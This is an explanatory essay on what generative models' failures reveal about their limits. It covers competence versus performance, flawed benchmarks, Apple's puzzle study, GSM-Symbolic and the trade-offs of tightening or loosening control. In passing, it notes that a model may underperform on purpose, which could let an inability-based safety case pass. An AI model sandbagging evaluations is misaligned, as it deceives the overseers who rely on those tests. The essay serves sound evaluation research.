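# What the failures of generative AI models show about their limits, and when better output should change how tightly they are controlled

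## The two inferences: from failures to limits, and from better output to more or less control

A generative model is a trained system that produces text, images, video, code or actions. When a model produces a bad output, people who follow such systems tend to conclude that it lacks some ability. After a run of better outputs, they tend to conclude that someone should supervise the model either more closely or less closely. By January 2020, people had already reasoned in both ways about GPT-2, a text generator from the American company OpenAI.

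That month the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in the online magazine The Gradient. Marcus had given GPT-2 an unfinished sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, which ended with "the total number is". GPT-2 continued with "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?'" In another test, with one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as 24 cookies. Marcus concluded that tracking objects and events over time was outside GPT-2's scope. He considers this ability central to how people understand language, and he argued that the field should consider investing in different approaches. Marcus also recalled that when OpenAI announced GPT-2, it publicly wondered whether the model was so good that releasing it would be dangerous.

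### From a failure to a limit

Marcus had more evidence than one sentence about trophies, but with the trophies alone the argument runs like this:

1. The model fails at task X. (GPT-2 gets the number of trophies wrong.)
2. Task X needs ability A. (Getting the number right takes an ability to track objects.)
3. So the model lacks A.
4. So systems of its kind will go on lacking A. (Networks that learn from text to predict the next word will not come to track objects.)

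Each line can go wrong even if everything above it is true.

First, an apparent failure may not be a failure. A failure case is a specific output that someone offers as evidence about a model because it is wrong or poor by a stated standard, and that standard can be disputed. Marcus counted it as a failure when GPT-2 had a speaker who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, claim to speak fluent Spanish. Scott Alexander, in *My Bet* (2022), objected that Americans do not tell each other, in English, that they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a sensible guess. When he reworded the prompt to ask for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, a version of the later model GPT-3 answered English. The five trophies output cannot be defended in this way.

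The task may also not require the ability it is meant to test. Facebook's chief AI scientist dismissed the trophy result as a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network on. If that is right, the missing ability is small-number arithmetic, and a system could finish the sentence correctly without tracking anything. Marcus answered with further failures that involved people, animals and places rather than quantities. This is the right sort of answer because it tests the rival explanation.

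Even when the failure is real and the task does need the ability, the model may still have that ability. Most tasks need several things at once, and a failure shows only that something necessary was missing. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that explores a three-dimensional environment for a reward and does not find it. The agent may not grasp that hidden objects still exist, or its memory or navigation may be poor, and an observer cannot tell which from the failure alone. Language models that miscounted the letters in "strawberry" may have received the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likens that failure to a limit of perception more than of thought.

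The forecast about systems of the same kind goes furthest beyond the evidence, partly because "kind" can mean a single model, a design, or everything that learns from text. Alexander gave the trophy sentence, word for word, to the GPT-3 version, which finished it with "three". Marcus replied, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, that the general weakness matters, not the particular strings. This one correct answer shows that a later model in the same line could produce the right number, but not whether that model tracks objects.

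### How a model produces an output

"Five" was one draw from a range of possible continuations, which matters to all of this. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of just twenty tokens.

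The usual conversion gives token i, with score s_i, the probability

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where T is a setting called temperature. Take invented scores for the trophy sentence: 2 for "three", 1 for "five", and nothing else in the running. At T = 1 "three" has a probability of 73% and "five" 27%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises "three" to 88%, and raising T to 2 cuts it to 62%. At temperature zero the software simply takes the highest score. So a model that ranks the right answer first can still print the wrong one, more than a quarter of the time at T = 1, and anyone who tries it once may catch it on a bad draw.

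Bad luck does not explain GPT-2's record. Marcus reported an accuracy of about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark, but also that answers varied wildly from one trial to the next. Marcus and Davis later published 157 tests of GPT-3 in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, nearly all of them run at two settings, one of which was temperature zero.

An agent is a model that software has connected to tools so that it can act. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that receives the same message several times. On one run it asks a clarifying question, on another it looks up the account, and on another it recommends passing the case to a human. Small differences between runs grow because each action changes what the model receives next. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation, because server load and rounding in the arithmetic can still shift the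 scores, and live databases and web pages change between runs.

### Cannot, does not, and does not always

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows under particular conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it does not presuppose a human mind. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can exist without the other. For example, a student can do well on an exam by cheating, or know the material and do badly because they panic.

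Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely to successes, and rarely ask whether a bad score is genuine. Their complaint is fair, but there are also grounds for suspecting good scores. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), step-by-step prompting and further training both improved results but still left substantial failures across the same family of problems. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a single success or failure does not settle whether a model has a capacity. Failures are often misleading because of task demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a model without training in following instructions may fail a test because it cannot answer in the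 required format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the others.

For practical purposes, capability is the more useful word. It means what a model can do under some realistic set of prompts, tools and attempts, whether or not it does so by default. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, say roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent. They count only the function that turns tokens into scores as the model, and treat the sampling settings, hidden instructions and content filters as background conditions. On this account, if a commercial chatbot never prints a working computer virus because a filter blocks it, its testers have learned nothing yet about whether the model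 could write one.

This gives "cannot" and "does not" separate meanings. A model *does not* do something if it fails as tested, and *cannot* do it if it would keep failing under every realistic combination of prompts, tools and attempts. In *GPT 3* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. His evidence included a vocabulary benchmark where GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's own paper but above 70% with better prompts. Trying to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training is called elicitation. Branwen's wording is slightly too strong, because a lucky guess proves nothing and a long, skilled search that finds nothing is some evidence of absence. But one convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, while the claim that it cannot also covers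 all the attempts nobody has made.

Some models can do a task but succeed only some of the time. Reliability is how consistently a model succeeds at what it can do, including how predictable its errors are. If an agent succeeds on nine attempts in ten, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Programmers often use the first, more generous calculation, called pass@k, to grade models that write code. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that two runs of the same prompt may differ by a renamed variable or by a different algorithm.

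Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the gap between capability and reliability in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, on a general assistant benchmark and on a simulated customer-service desk. One of their measures averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time on every task, so it measures consistency separately from skill. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only slightly. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, as Rabanser and colleagues concede, but the result is enough to show that reliability can't be inferred from a capability score.

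### From better output to more or less control

OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2 rested on the quality of its text. An argument that starts from better output can end in tighter control:

1. The model's output has improved.
2. The improvement reflects greater ability.
3. A more able model can do more harm, through its own actions or in the hands of someone who misuses it.
4. So people should tighten control.

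From the same starting point, others reach the opposite conclusion:

1. The model's output has improved, so it makes fewer errors.
2. People check the output in order to catch errors.
3. So checking has less to catch.
4. So people can loosen control.

Until their last lines these arguments do not conflict, because they answer different questions. The case for loosening is about how often the model will get its assigned work wrong. The case for tightening is about how much damage could follow if the model went wrong or somebody turned it to a harmful use. Rabanser and colleagues borrow a formula from classical risk analysis that has a place for both, in which risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Say that an agent breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a risk of 0.01. Its successor breaks a rule in only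 2% of tasks but has the skill and the permissions to do worse, with an average severity of 0.75. The error rate has halved and the risk has risen to 0.015. (The numbers are invented, and the formula as they use it covers an agent's mistakes in legitimate work, not deliberate misuse.)

The steps in between can also fail. Output can improve without the model improving. In late 2019 The Economist printed an interview with GPT-2, and according to Marcus there were four weaker answers for each one printed. A model that gets better at finding software flaws may be able to do much more harm, whereas getting better at verse adds little. Checking is no less useful when a model makes fewer errors if nobody can predict where the remaining ones will occur. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent with a 90% success rate whose failures follow no pattern. People may still find it helpful as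 an assistant, because someone reviews its output before it takes effect, but they could not accept the same failures from an agent working alone.

"More control" and "less control" are also too coarse to act on. Control covers any restriction or oversight that people place on a model, and the options run from the whole technology down to a single step:

- pausing development, so that nobody trains the next model for a time;
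- withholding a finished model, or releasing it in stages;
- restricting access to chosen users, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 for about 18 months;
- limiting permissions, such as which files, accounts, tools or websites an agent can reach;
- filtering what goes into the model and what comes out;
- monitoring its behaviour and investigating incidents;
- requiring a person to approve individual actions, such as a refund or a deletion.

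A company can loosen one of these while tightening another. For example, it might stop reviewing every line of a coding agent's work but remove the agent's access to the live database.

Both inferences matter when a developer has to justify a choice among these controls. Some companies' policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability fixed in advance at which the company must add stronger safeguards. A developer may also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest safety case is the inability argument that the model is safe enough because it cannot do the harmful thing. This argument also infers a limit from failures, but with more at stake, and the tests may have shown only that the model does not do the harmful thing, not that it cannot.

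Anyone making or checking these inferences should first find out whether the test caused the failure, then work out which ability is missing and how many failures it takes to establish a limit on what the model can do. Next, they should estimate how long that limit will last and judge whether the model has reached a danger threshold. The decision to tighten or loosen control comes last because it depends on all of these answers.

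## Checking whether the test caused the failure

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, and it makes sense to start with those that are quickest to check. These checks are whether the expected answer is right, whether anyone can solve the task, and whether a full answer fits within the model's length limit. Slower checks include whether the answer format requires something extra, whether the model had the prompts and tools it would have in real use, and, if a critic compares models with people, whether the people worked under the same conditions.

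### Is the expected answer right?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined fifteen older benchmarks. Leading models already did well on most of them, and developers tended to blame the remaining errors on bad questions. Some of the questions were indeed bad. One item in SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the key gives 2. An item in GSM8K, also a set of school word problems, is inconsistent, giving the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end.

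To clean the benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and threw out questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They call the result a "platinum" benchmark, meaning that a perfect score is possible. From 300 GSM8K questions, they discarded 26 and corrected the answer to one. These counts are minimums, because the method misses any bad question on which all the models agreed with the key.

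On SVAMP, the average model made 18.8 errors before the cleaning and 4.3 after, so 77% of the apparent errors came from faulty questions and weren't evidence against the models. The share was 48% on GSM8K but only 10% on the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

The errors that remained were real, and the faulty questions had obscured patterns in them. In one Winograd item, a person stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. Three models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students would need, correctly calculated 737 and then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. The models date from January 2025 or earlier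 and companies have since replaced them, but Rabanser and colleagues found only a slight rise in reliability up to mid-2026, so newer models may still make errors of this kind.

### Can anyone solve it, and does the answer fit?

In June 2025 a group at Apple published a much more ambitious claim about failure. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one notch at a time, with a simulator to check every move:

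- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third, one disc at a time and never a larger disc on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones, using a single gap between them.
- River Crossing: ferry pairs of actors and agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

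Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning switched on, almost always solved Hanoi with five discs but failed with about eight or more. It failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less working, although most were well below the token limit. Putting the solution procedure into the prompt did not meaningfully improve results on the two puzzles where Shojaee and colleagues tried it. They suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

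The length of a Hanoi solution is easy to work out. To move n discs, a solver has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2^n − 1. Fifteen discs therefore need 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 moves. A reply to Apple by Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which the model Claude Opus drafted, puts each move at about 10 tokens. At that rate the fifteen-disc solution takes some 328,000 tokens, five times what the models were allowed. Twelve discs fit (4,095 moves, about 41,000 tokens) and thirteen do not. A score of zero on thirteen discs or more is a fact about the token limit.

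Lawsen also found that Apple had set River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) confirms that the puzzle is unsolvable above three pairs with a boat for two and above five pairs with a boat for three. A boat for four was enough at every size tested. With six pairs, the twelve people and the boat can be in at most 8,192 arrangements, so a short program could have tried them all before Apple gave the puzzle to any model.

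In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi above twelve discs and River Crossing above five pairs, though they say they made the second change because a larger boat alters the nature of the puzzle. The objections were right, but they don't explain most of the collapse. An eight-disc Hanoi solution has 255 moves and takes about 2,550 tokens, yet the models typically made their first illegal move at around move 40. River Crossing with three pairs has a short solution.

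Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that the models stopped early because they wrongly estimated how many tokens they had left. The evidence is a model's output, posted on Twitter, which breaks off with a remark about not making the answer too long. Stopping early might explain incomplete lists of moves, but not a list that contains an illegal move.

A small chance of error on each move could also explain the sudden drop. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the five-disc puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disc puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle about three times in 100,000. Its scores would collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) make a more careful version of this argument in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, using about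 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks. They found that the simple calculation, which assumes independent errors, fits the results badly, while a formula in which small errors build up across the text usually fits well. Apple's data are also evidence against a constant error rate, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

### Does the format demand something extra?

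Apple told models to find the shortest sequence of moves in Blocks World, but its simulator accepted any sequence that worked. Lawsen points out that finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in large cases, but finding a nearly shortest one is easy. A model that followed the instruction was attempting a much harder task than it needed to pass.

This is a task demand. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) measured how much such demands lower performance. The study tested four abilities in 13 openly available models, using a more demanding method and a less demanding one for each ability. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

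| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning: continue a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Reflective reasoning: resist a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one |
| Word prediction: finish a passage | Find the word's probability after a question about what comes next | Find the word's probability straight after the passage |
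| Grammar: tell a correct sentence from an incorrect one | Answer "1" or "2" when asked which is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

In one reflective problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is that the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50.

The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for three of the abilities but not for reflective reasoning, and it hardly appeared in the Pythia family of models. Hu and Frank also tested a single model on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training, and the gap narrowed as training progressed.

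Hu and Frank had predicted this from research on children. Infants of six to nine months will look towards an object that someone names, long before they can say the word, and an awkward test lowers younger children's scores more than older children's. By analogy, a small model has little capacity to spare for interpreting a question or holding on to an intermediate result, so any extra demand lowers its performance more. The pattern fits this explanation, but Hu and Frank did not look inside the models to confirm it.

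Guessing may account for part of the gap. A model with no reflective ability can pick the right answer from two options half the time, but it will almost never write that answer unaided. Guessing alone would therefore open a wide gap in weak models and close it in strong ones. The grammar results are better evidence because a guesser gets 50% by either method, although their statistical result was the weakest of the three (p = 0.046).

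These were small models by today's standards, but format still causes errors in much larger ones. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play Checker Jumping and write out the whole board after each move. On the hardest steps, its main error was writing one B too many in a long run of Bs, the letter for a blue checker. Hanoi discs are numbered, which makes the position easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help too, but they have not tried it.

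Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that if a model fails a test of some ability, it must lack the ability. They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can cause the failure instead: task demands, limits on how much computation the model can do before it answers, and interference from another process inside the model. In their example of interference, a small network had learned a general method for a type of addition but still did badly on new sums, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with the method. Its scores improved once further training had removed the memorised answers.

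On their account, a task demand is auxiliary only if it lowers the score and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. It can be hard to tell whether a demand meets both conditions. Lewis and Mitchell gave models letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", and performance fell when they shuffled the alphabet. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letter positions, which models do badly without a tool for running code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

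### Did the model have the prompts and tools it would have in use?

The second of those factors, limited computation, explains why models failed at Web of Lies, a task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. In a typical problem, Ana tells the truth, Ben says that Ana lies, and Cal says that Ben tells the truth. The model has to decide whether Cal tells the truth. (Ben is lying, so Cal is too.) In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues found that the best models scored about 50%, no better than chance, when they had to answer immediately. The same models scored above 90% when the prompt included worked examples that went through the statements one at a time.

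These models could follow a chain of three or four statements, but only if they wrote something down along the way. Anyone who had seen only the first result could reasonably have concluded that they couldn't follow it at all. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a standard language model cannot solve many step-by-step problems in the computation it does for a single token, and that each further token it writes gives it more computation to use. Developers have since trained their reasoning models to write out steps. In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues still told ordinary models to think step by step, but left the instruction out for reasoning models.

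People rarely use a model on its own. Van Duijn and colleagues call the code around a model its harness. This code builds the prompts, calls the tools, keeps track of what has happened so far and runs the loop that turns a text generator into an agent. Testing a model with and without its harness can give opposite results, and both can be correct.

Much of the argument about Apple's study was about whether the test caused the failures. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen discs, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can reach it by hand. The ban makes sense for measuring how well a model carries out a long procedure unaided, but not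 for judging what a coding agent might do with a computer.

The results since then depend heavily on the harness. In November 2025 Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Their software asked for one move at a time, showed the model only what it needed for that move, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, the errors are independent and there is only one rival answer, the right move wins with probability

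p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes lets through about one wrong move in 970,000, which is too many for a task of a million moves. A lead of four lets through one in 96 million. According to Meyerson and colleagues, fairly small models without special reasoning training are enough.

Voting works only if the errors are scattered. In Checker Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found a few steps where GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than right, so adding votes only reinforced the mistake. They avoided this by having the model write eight moves ahead from neighbouring positions and pooling the predictions. With 17 checkers of each colour (323 moves), GPT-5.2 then succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with none when it took each move in isolation. It used no tools, but the prompt contained the winning strategy.

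*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of models without such help, covering six models on nine puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed stable on River Crossing at levels where the others often collapsed. On Hanoi, every model managed the two easiest levels, but by the fourth, all except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had collapsed entirely. Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle shortcuts.

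However, their study needs the same checks as Apple's. They count an answer as a "collapse" if their software cannot read it or if the token budget runs out before the answer is complete, and they did not raise the budget for harder puzzles. Their published procedure for marking Checker Jumping is also too lenient, because it accepts a jump over a checker of the same colour, which the rules forbid.

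*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on Blocks World. Gemini 3.0 Pro's written reasoning grows in step with the complexity of the plan, whereas the models Apple tested cut theirs short.

### Did people get the same conditions?

Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had been given.

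The comparison can also be unfair to people, for instance when a model can write thousands of words of working but the human subjects must answer in their heads. Researchers can address either problem by listing what each side received (instructions, examples, practice, time, paper, tools) and matching these conditions as closely as possible.

### Excusing every failure

These checks can be used to excuse any failure, because in principle something other than a lack of ability could always explain it. A model may have knowledge that shows only in a lucky run, or it may even underperform on purpose. But if a model's defender blames the answer key, then the format, then the prompt and then the number of attempts, no result will ever count against the claim that the model has the ability, and testing it becomes pointless.

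An explanation that blames the test is worth considering if it makes a prediction. If the format caused the failure, the score should rise when the format changes, as it did on Web of Lies when the models could write out their steps. Some of Apple's critics blamed random sampling, arguing that an unlucky draw was bound to come up over hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running the model DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, but removing the randomness did not prevent the collapse. The model collapsed at eight discs, whereas with ordinary sampling it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine. Counting how many of the failed lists break off while every move so far is legal could similarly test Lawsen's suggestion that models choose to stop early.

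The help must also not solve the problem for the model. Hanoi is a stock programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues say that solutions to it very likely appear in the models' training data. A correct fifteen-disc program may therefore show only that a model remembers the exercise. It does not show that the model could solve an unfamiliar puzzle or carry out 32,767 steps without a mistake. Lawsen also acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. A puzzle with altered rules, for which no ready-made program exists, would be a better test. Similarly, when Pushkin and Abbé supply the strategy, GPT-5.2's success shows that it can carry out the strategy but not that it could find it.

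It helps if the tester decides beforehand which prompts, tools, token budget and number of attempts are fair for the claim being tested, and what score would count as failure, and then accepts the result. By that standard, part of Apple's study is still valid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working unaided, failed to solve River Crossing with three pairs, even though the puzzle has an 11-move solution and the model had 64,000 tokens to find it.

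## Working out which ability is missing

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistake about how many six-seat buses 4,422 students need still counts as an error after the checks on the test, but it does not show which ability the model lacked. The model divided correctly, reaching 737 before it rounded up. It may round up in bus problems out of habit, even when no students are left over, or something about these particular numbers may trigger the error. Sharing 4,422 pencils equally among six classes requires the same division but gives no reason to round up. A model with the bus habit should answer that problem correctly, while a model that has trouble with these numbers should get it wrong too.

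This method, controlled variation, has four steps:

1. Name the ability that seems to be missing.
2. Name a rival explanation for the failure.
3. Find a variation of the task on which the two predict different results.
4. Run it many times, since any single output may be a bad draw.

The third step is the hard one. Making a task harder would lower a model's score under almost any explanation of its failure, so the lower score doesn't show which explanation is right.

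### New names, new numbers and an irrelevant clause

The best-known use of the method also shows how it can go wrong. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, tested whether language models reason through school arithmetic problems or match each problem to similar ones in their training data and copy the steps. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. Someone who can solve the original question should be able to solve the new versions, but a system that copies may make mistakes.

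Other sets of problems added one or two clauses that required more calculation, or a single clause irrelevant to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

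The study covered 25 models. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of them:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One more relevant clause | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
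| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the whole pattern as support for the hypothesis that models were copying reasoning steps from their training data. The last column is the most informative because adding an irrelevant clause to a problem lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points, while adding a relevant one lowered it by only one point, so the extra length cannot explain the drop.

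### Whether the smaller drops were real

The evidence for the fall from the first column to the second is much weaker. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that a score on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model's true success rate is 88%, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or about 3.2 points, so chance could easily produce any score from 82 to 94. Phi-3.5-mini's 82.1 falls inside that range. Testing each of the 25 models separately, they found that three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. The models taken together gave weak evidence of a decline. The irrelevant clause, by contrast, significantly lowered every model's score.

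The new numbers were also bigger. In Apple's example template, the original question has 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues used separate addition tests to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that problem right 82.1% of the time with Apple's numbers, and 86.6% with numbers close to the original. The extra arithmetic errors alone could therefore lower its score on this template by 4.5 points, and its total measured drop was 5.9 points.

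Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop is not significant on their critics' assumptions, but they do not think extensive statistical testing adds much to their paper's main point. This is a poor defence when the difference is only a few points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, all with openly available weights, and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. They then looked for the causes by rewriting the worked examples at the top of the prompt:

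- With phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the sums. This suggests weak arithmetic.
- With gemma-2b, it disappeared when the examples listed every known quantity under a heading. This suggests trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which thing.
- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral showed the drop only with the standard prompt, and larger numbers did not account for it. Here copying from training data, Apple's own explanation, fits best.
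- Llama-3-8B often returned an empty answer when the examples changed, as if the unfamiliar format and the problem together were too much.

These are hypotheses inferred from the models' behaviour, as Długosz and colleagues stress, and the models are small and old. Even so, averaging the results over all the models would have hidden at least four different problems.

### What the irrelevant clause disrupts

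The large drop from irrelevant clauses needs a separate explanation. School problems rarely contain irrelevant facts, so a solver might assume the small kiwis matter and subtract them. A forum post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), tested this idea. Apple had not released its irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, 945 of them usable. GPT-5.5 then filtered out those that a reasonable solver might use, such as one saying that referees had later confirmed three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A clause about unpaid days off in a month that the question was not about passed the filter.

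GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same large drop on the unsorted clauses, but lost only zero to two points on the 117 clauses that passed, which is indistinguishable from no loss. GPT-4o was also in Apple's original study, so the difference comes from the clauses and not from progress since 2024.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. With 117 questions, the test could have missed a small drop. The sorter was also a language model, so it may have rejected clauses that confuse language models but would not confuse a person. However, when a second sorter, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. For some models, Apple's own data also count against the idea that they merely assume every fact matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause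 that the solution ignored. These examples should have corrected such an assumption, but Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

Other tests of newer models give mixed results. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy on 60 problems in Bangla when two irrelevant facts were added. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points on Bangla problems in *DAGGER* (2026). On logic problems in English, *QMFOL* (2026) found relatively small declines for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with up to 20 distractors. Most of the open models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) held steady with 32 irrelevant rules, but a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64. The weakness persists, but it varies with the model, the language and the kind of distraction, which would not happen if the models were generally unable to reason.

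Researchers can also look inside a model. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied Llama-3.3-70B, which processes text in 80 successive layers. They compared irrelevant clauses with neutral filler of the same length that contained the same numbers, and measured what information was present at each layer just before the model answered. Information about the story's names and objects had faded by layer 22. The choice of operations was set by layer 36, the numbers appeared at layer 40, and the answer was present by the last layer.

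An irrelevant clause disrupted the second of these stages, the choice of operations. Qu and Gomes traced the fault to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Amplifying the heads that worked against the wrong plan corrected about half of the failures without further training. So this model has an orderly procedure for word problems, but the irrelevant clause disrupts one step. Millière and Rathkopf would call this interference, and neither "reasoning" nor "pattern matching" describes the model's behavior well.

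### When the model could have done better

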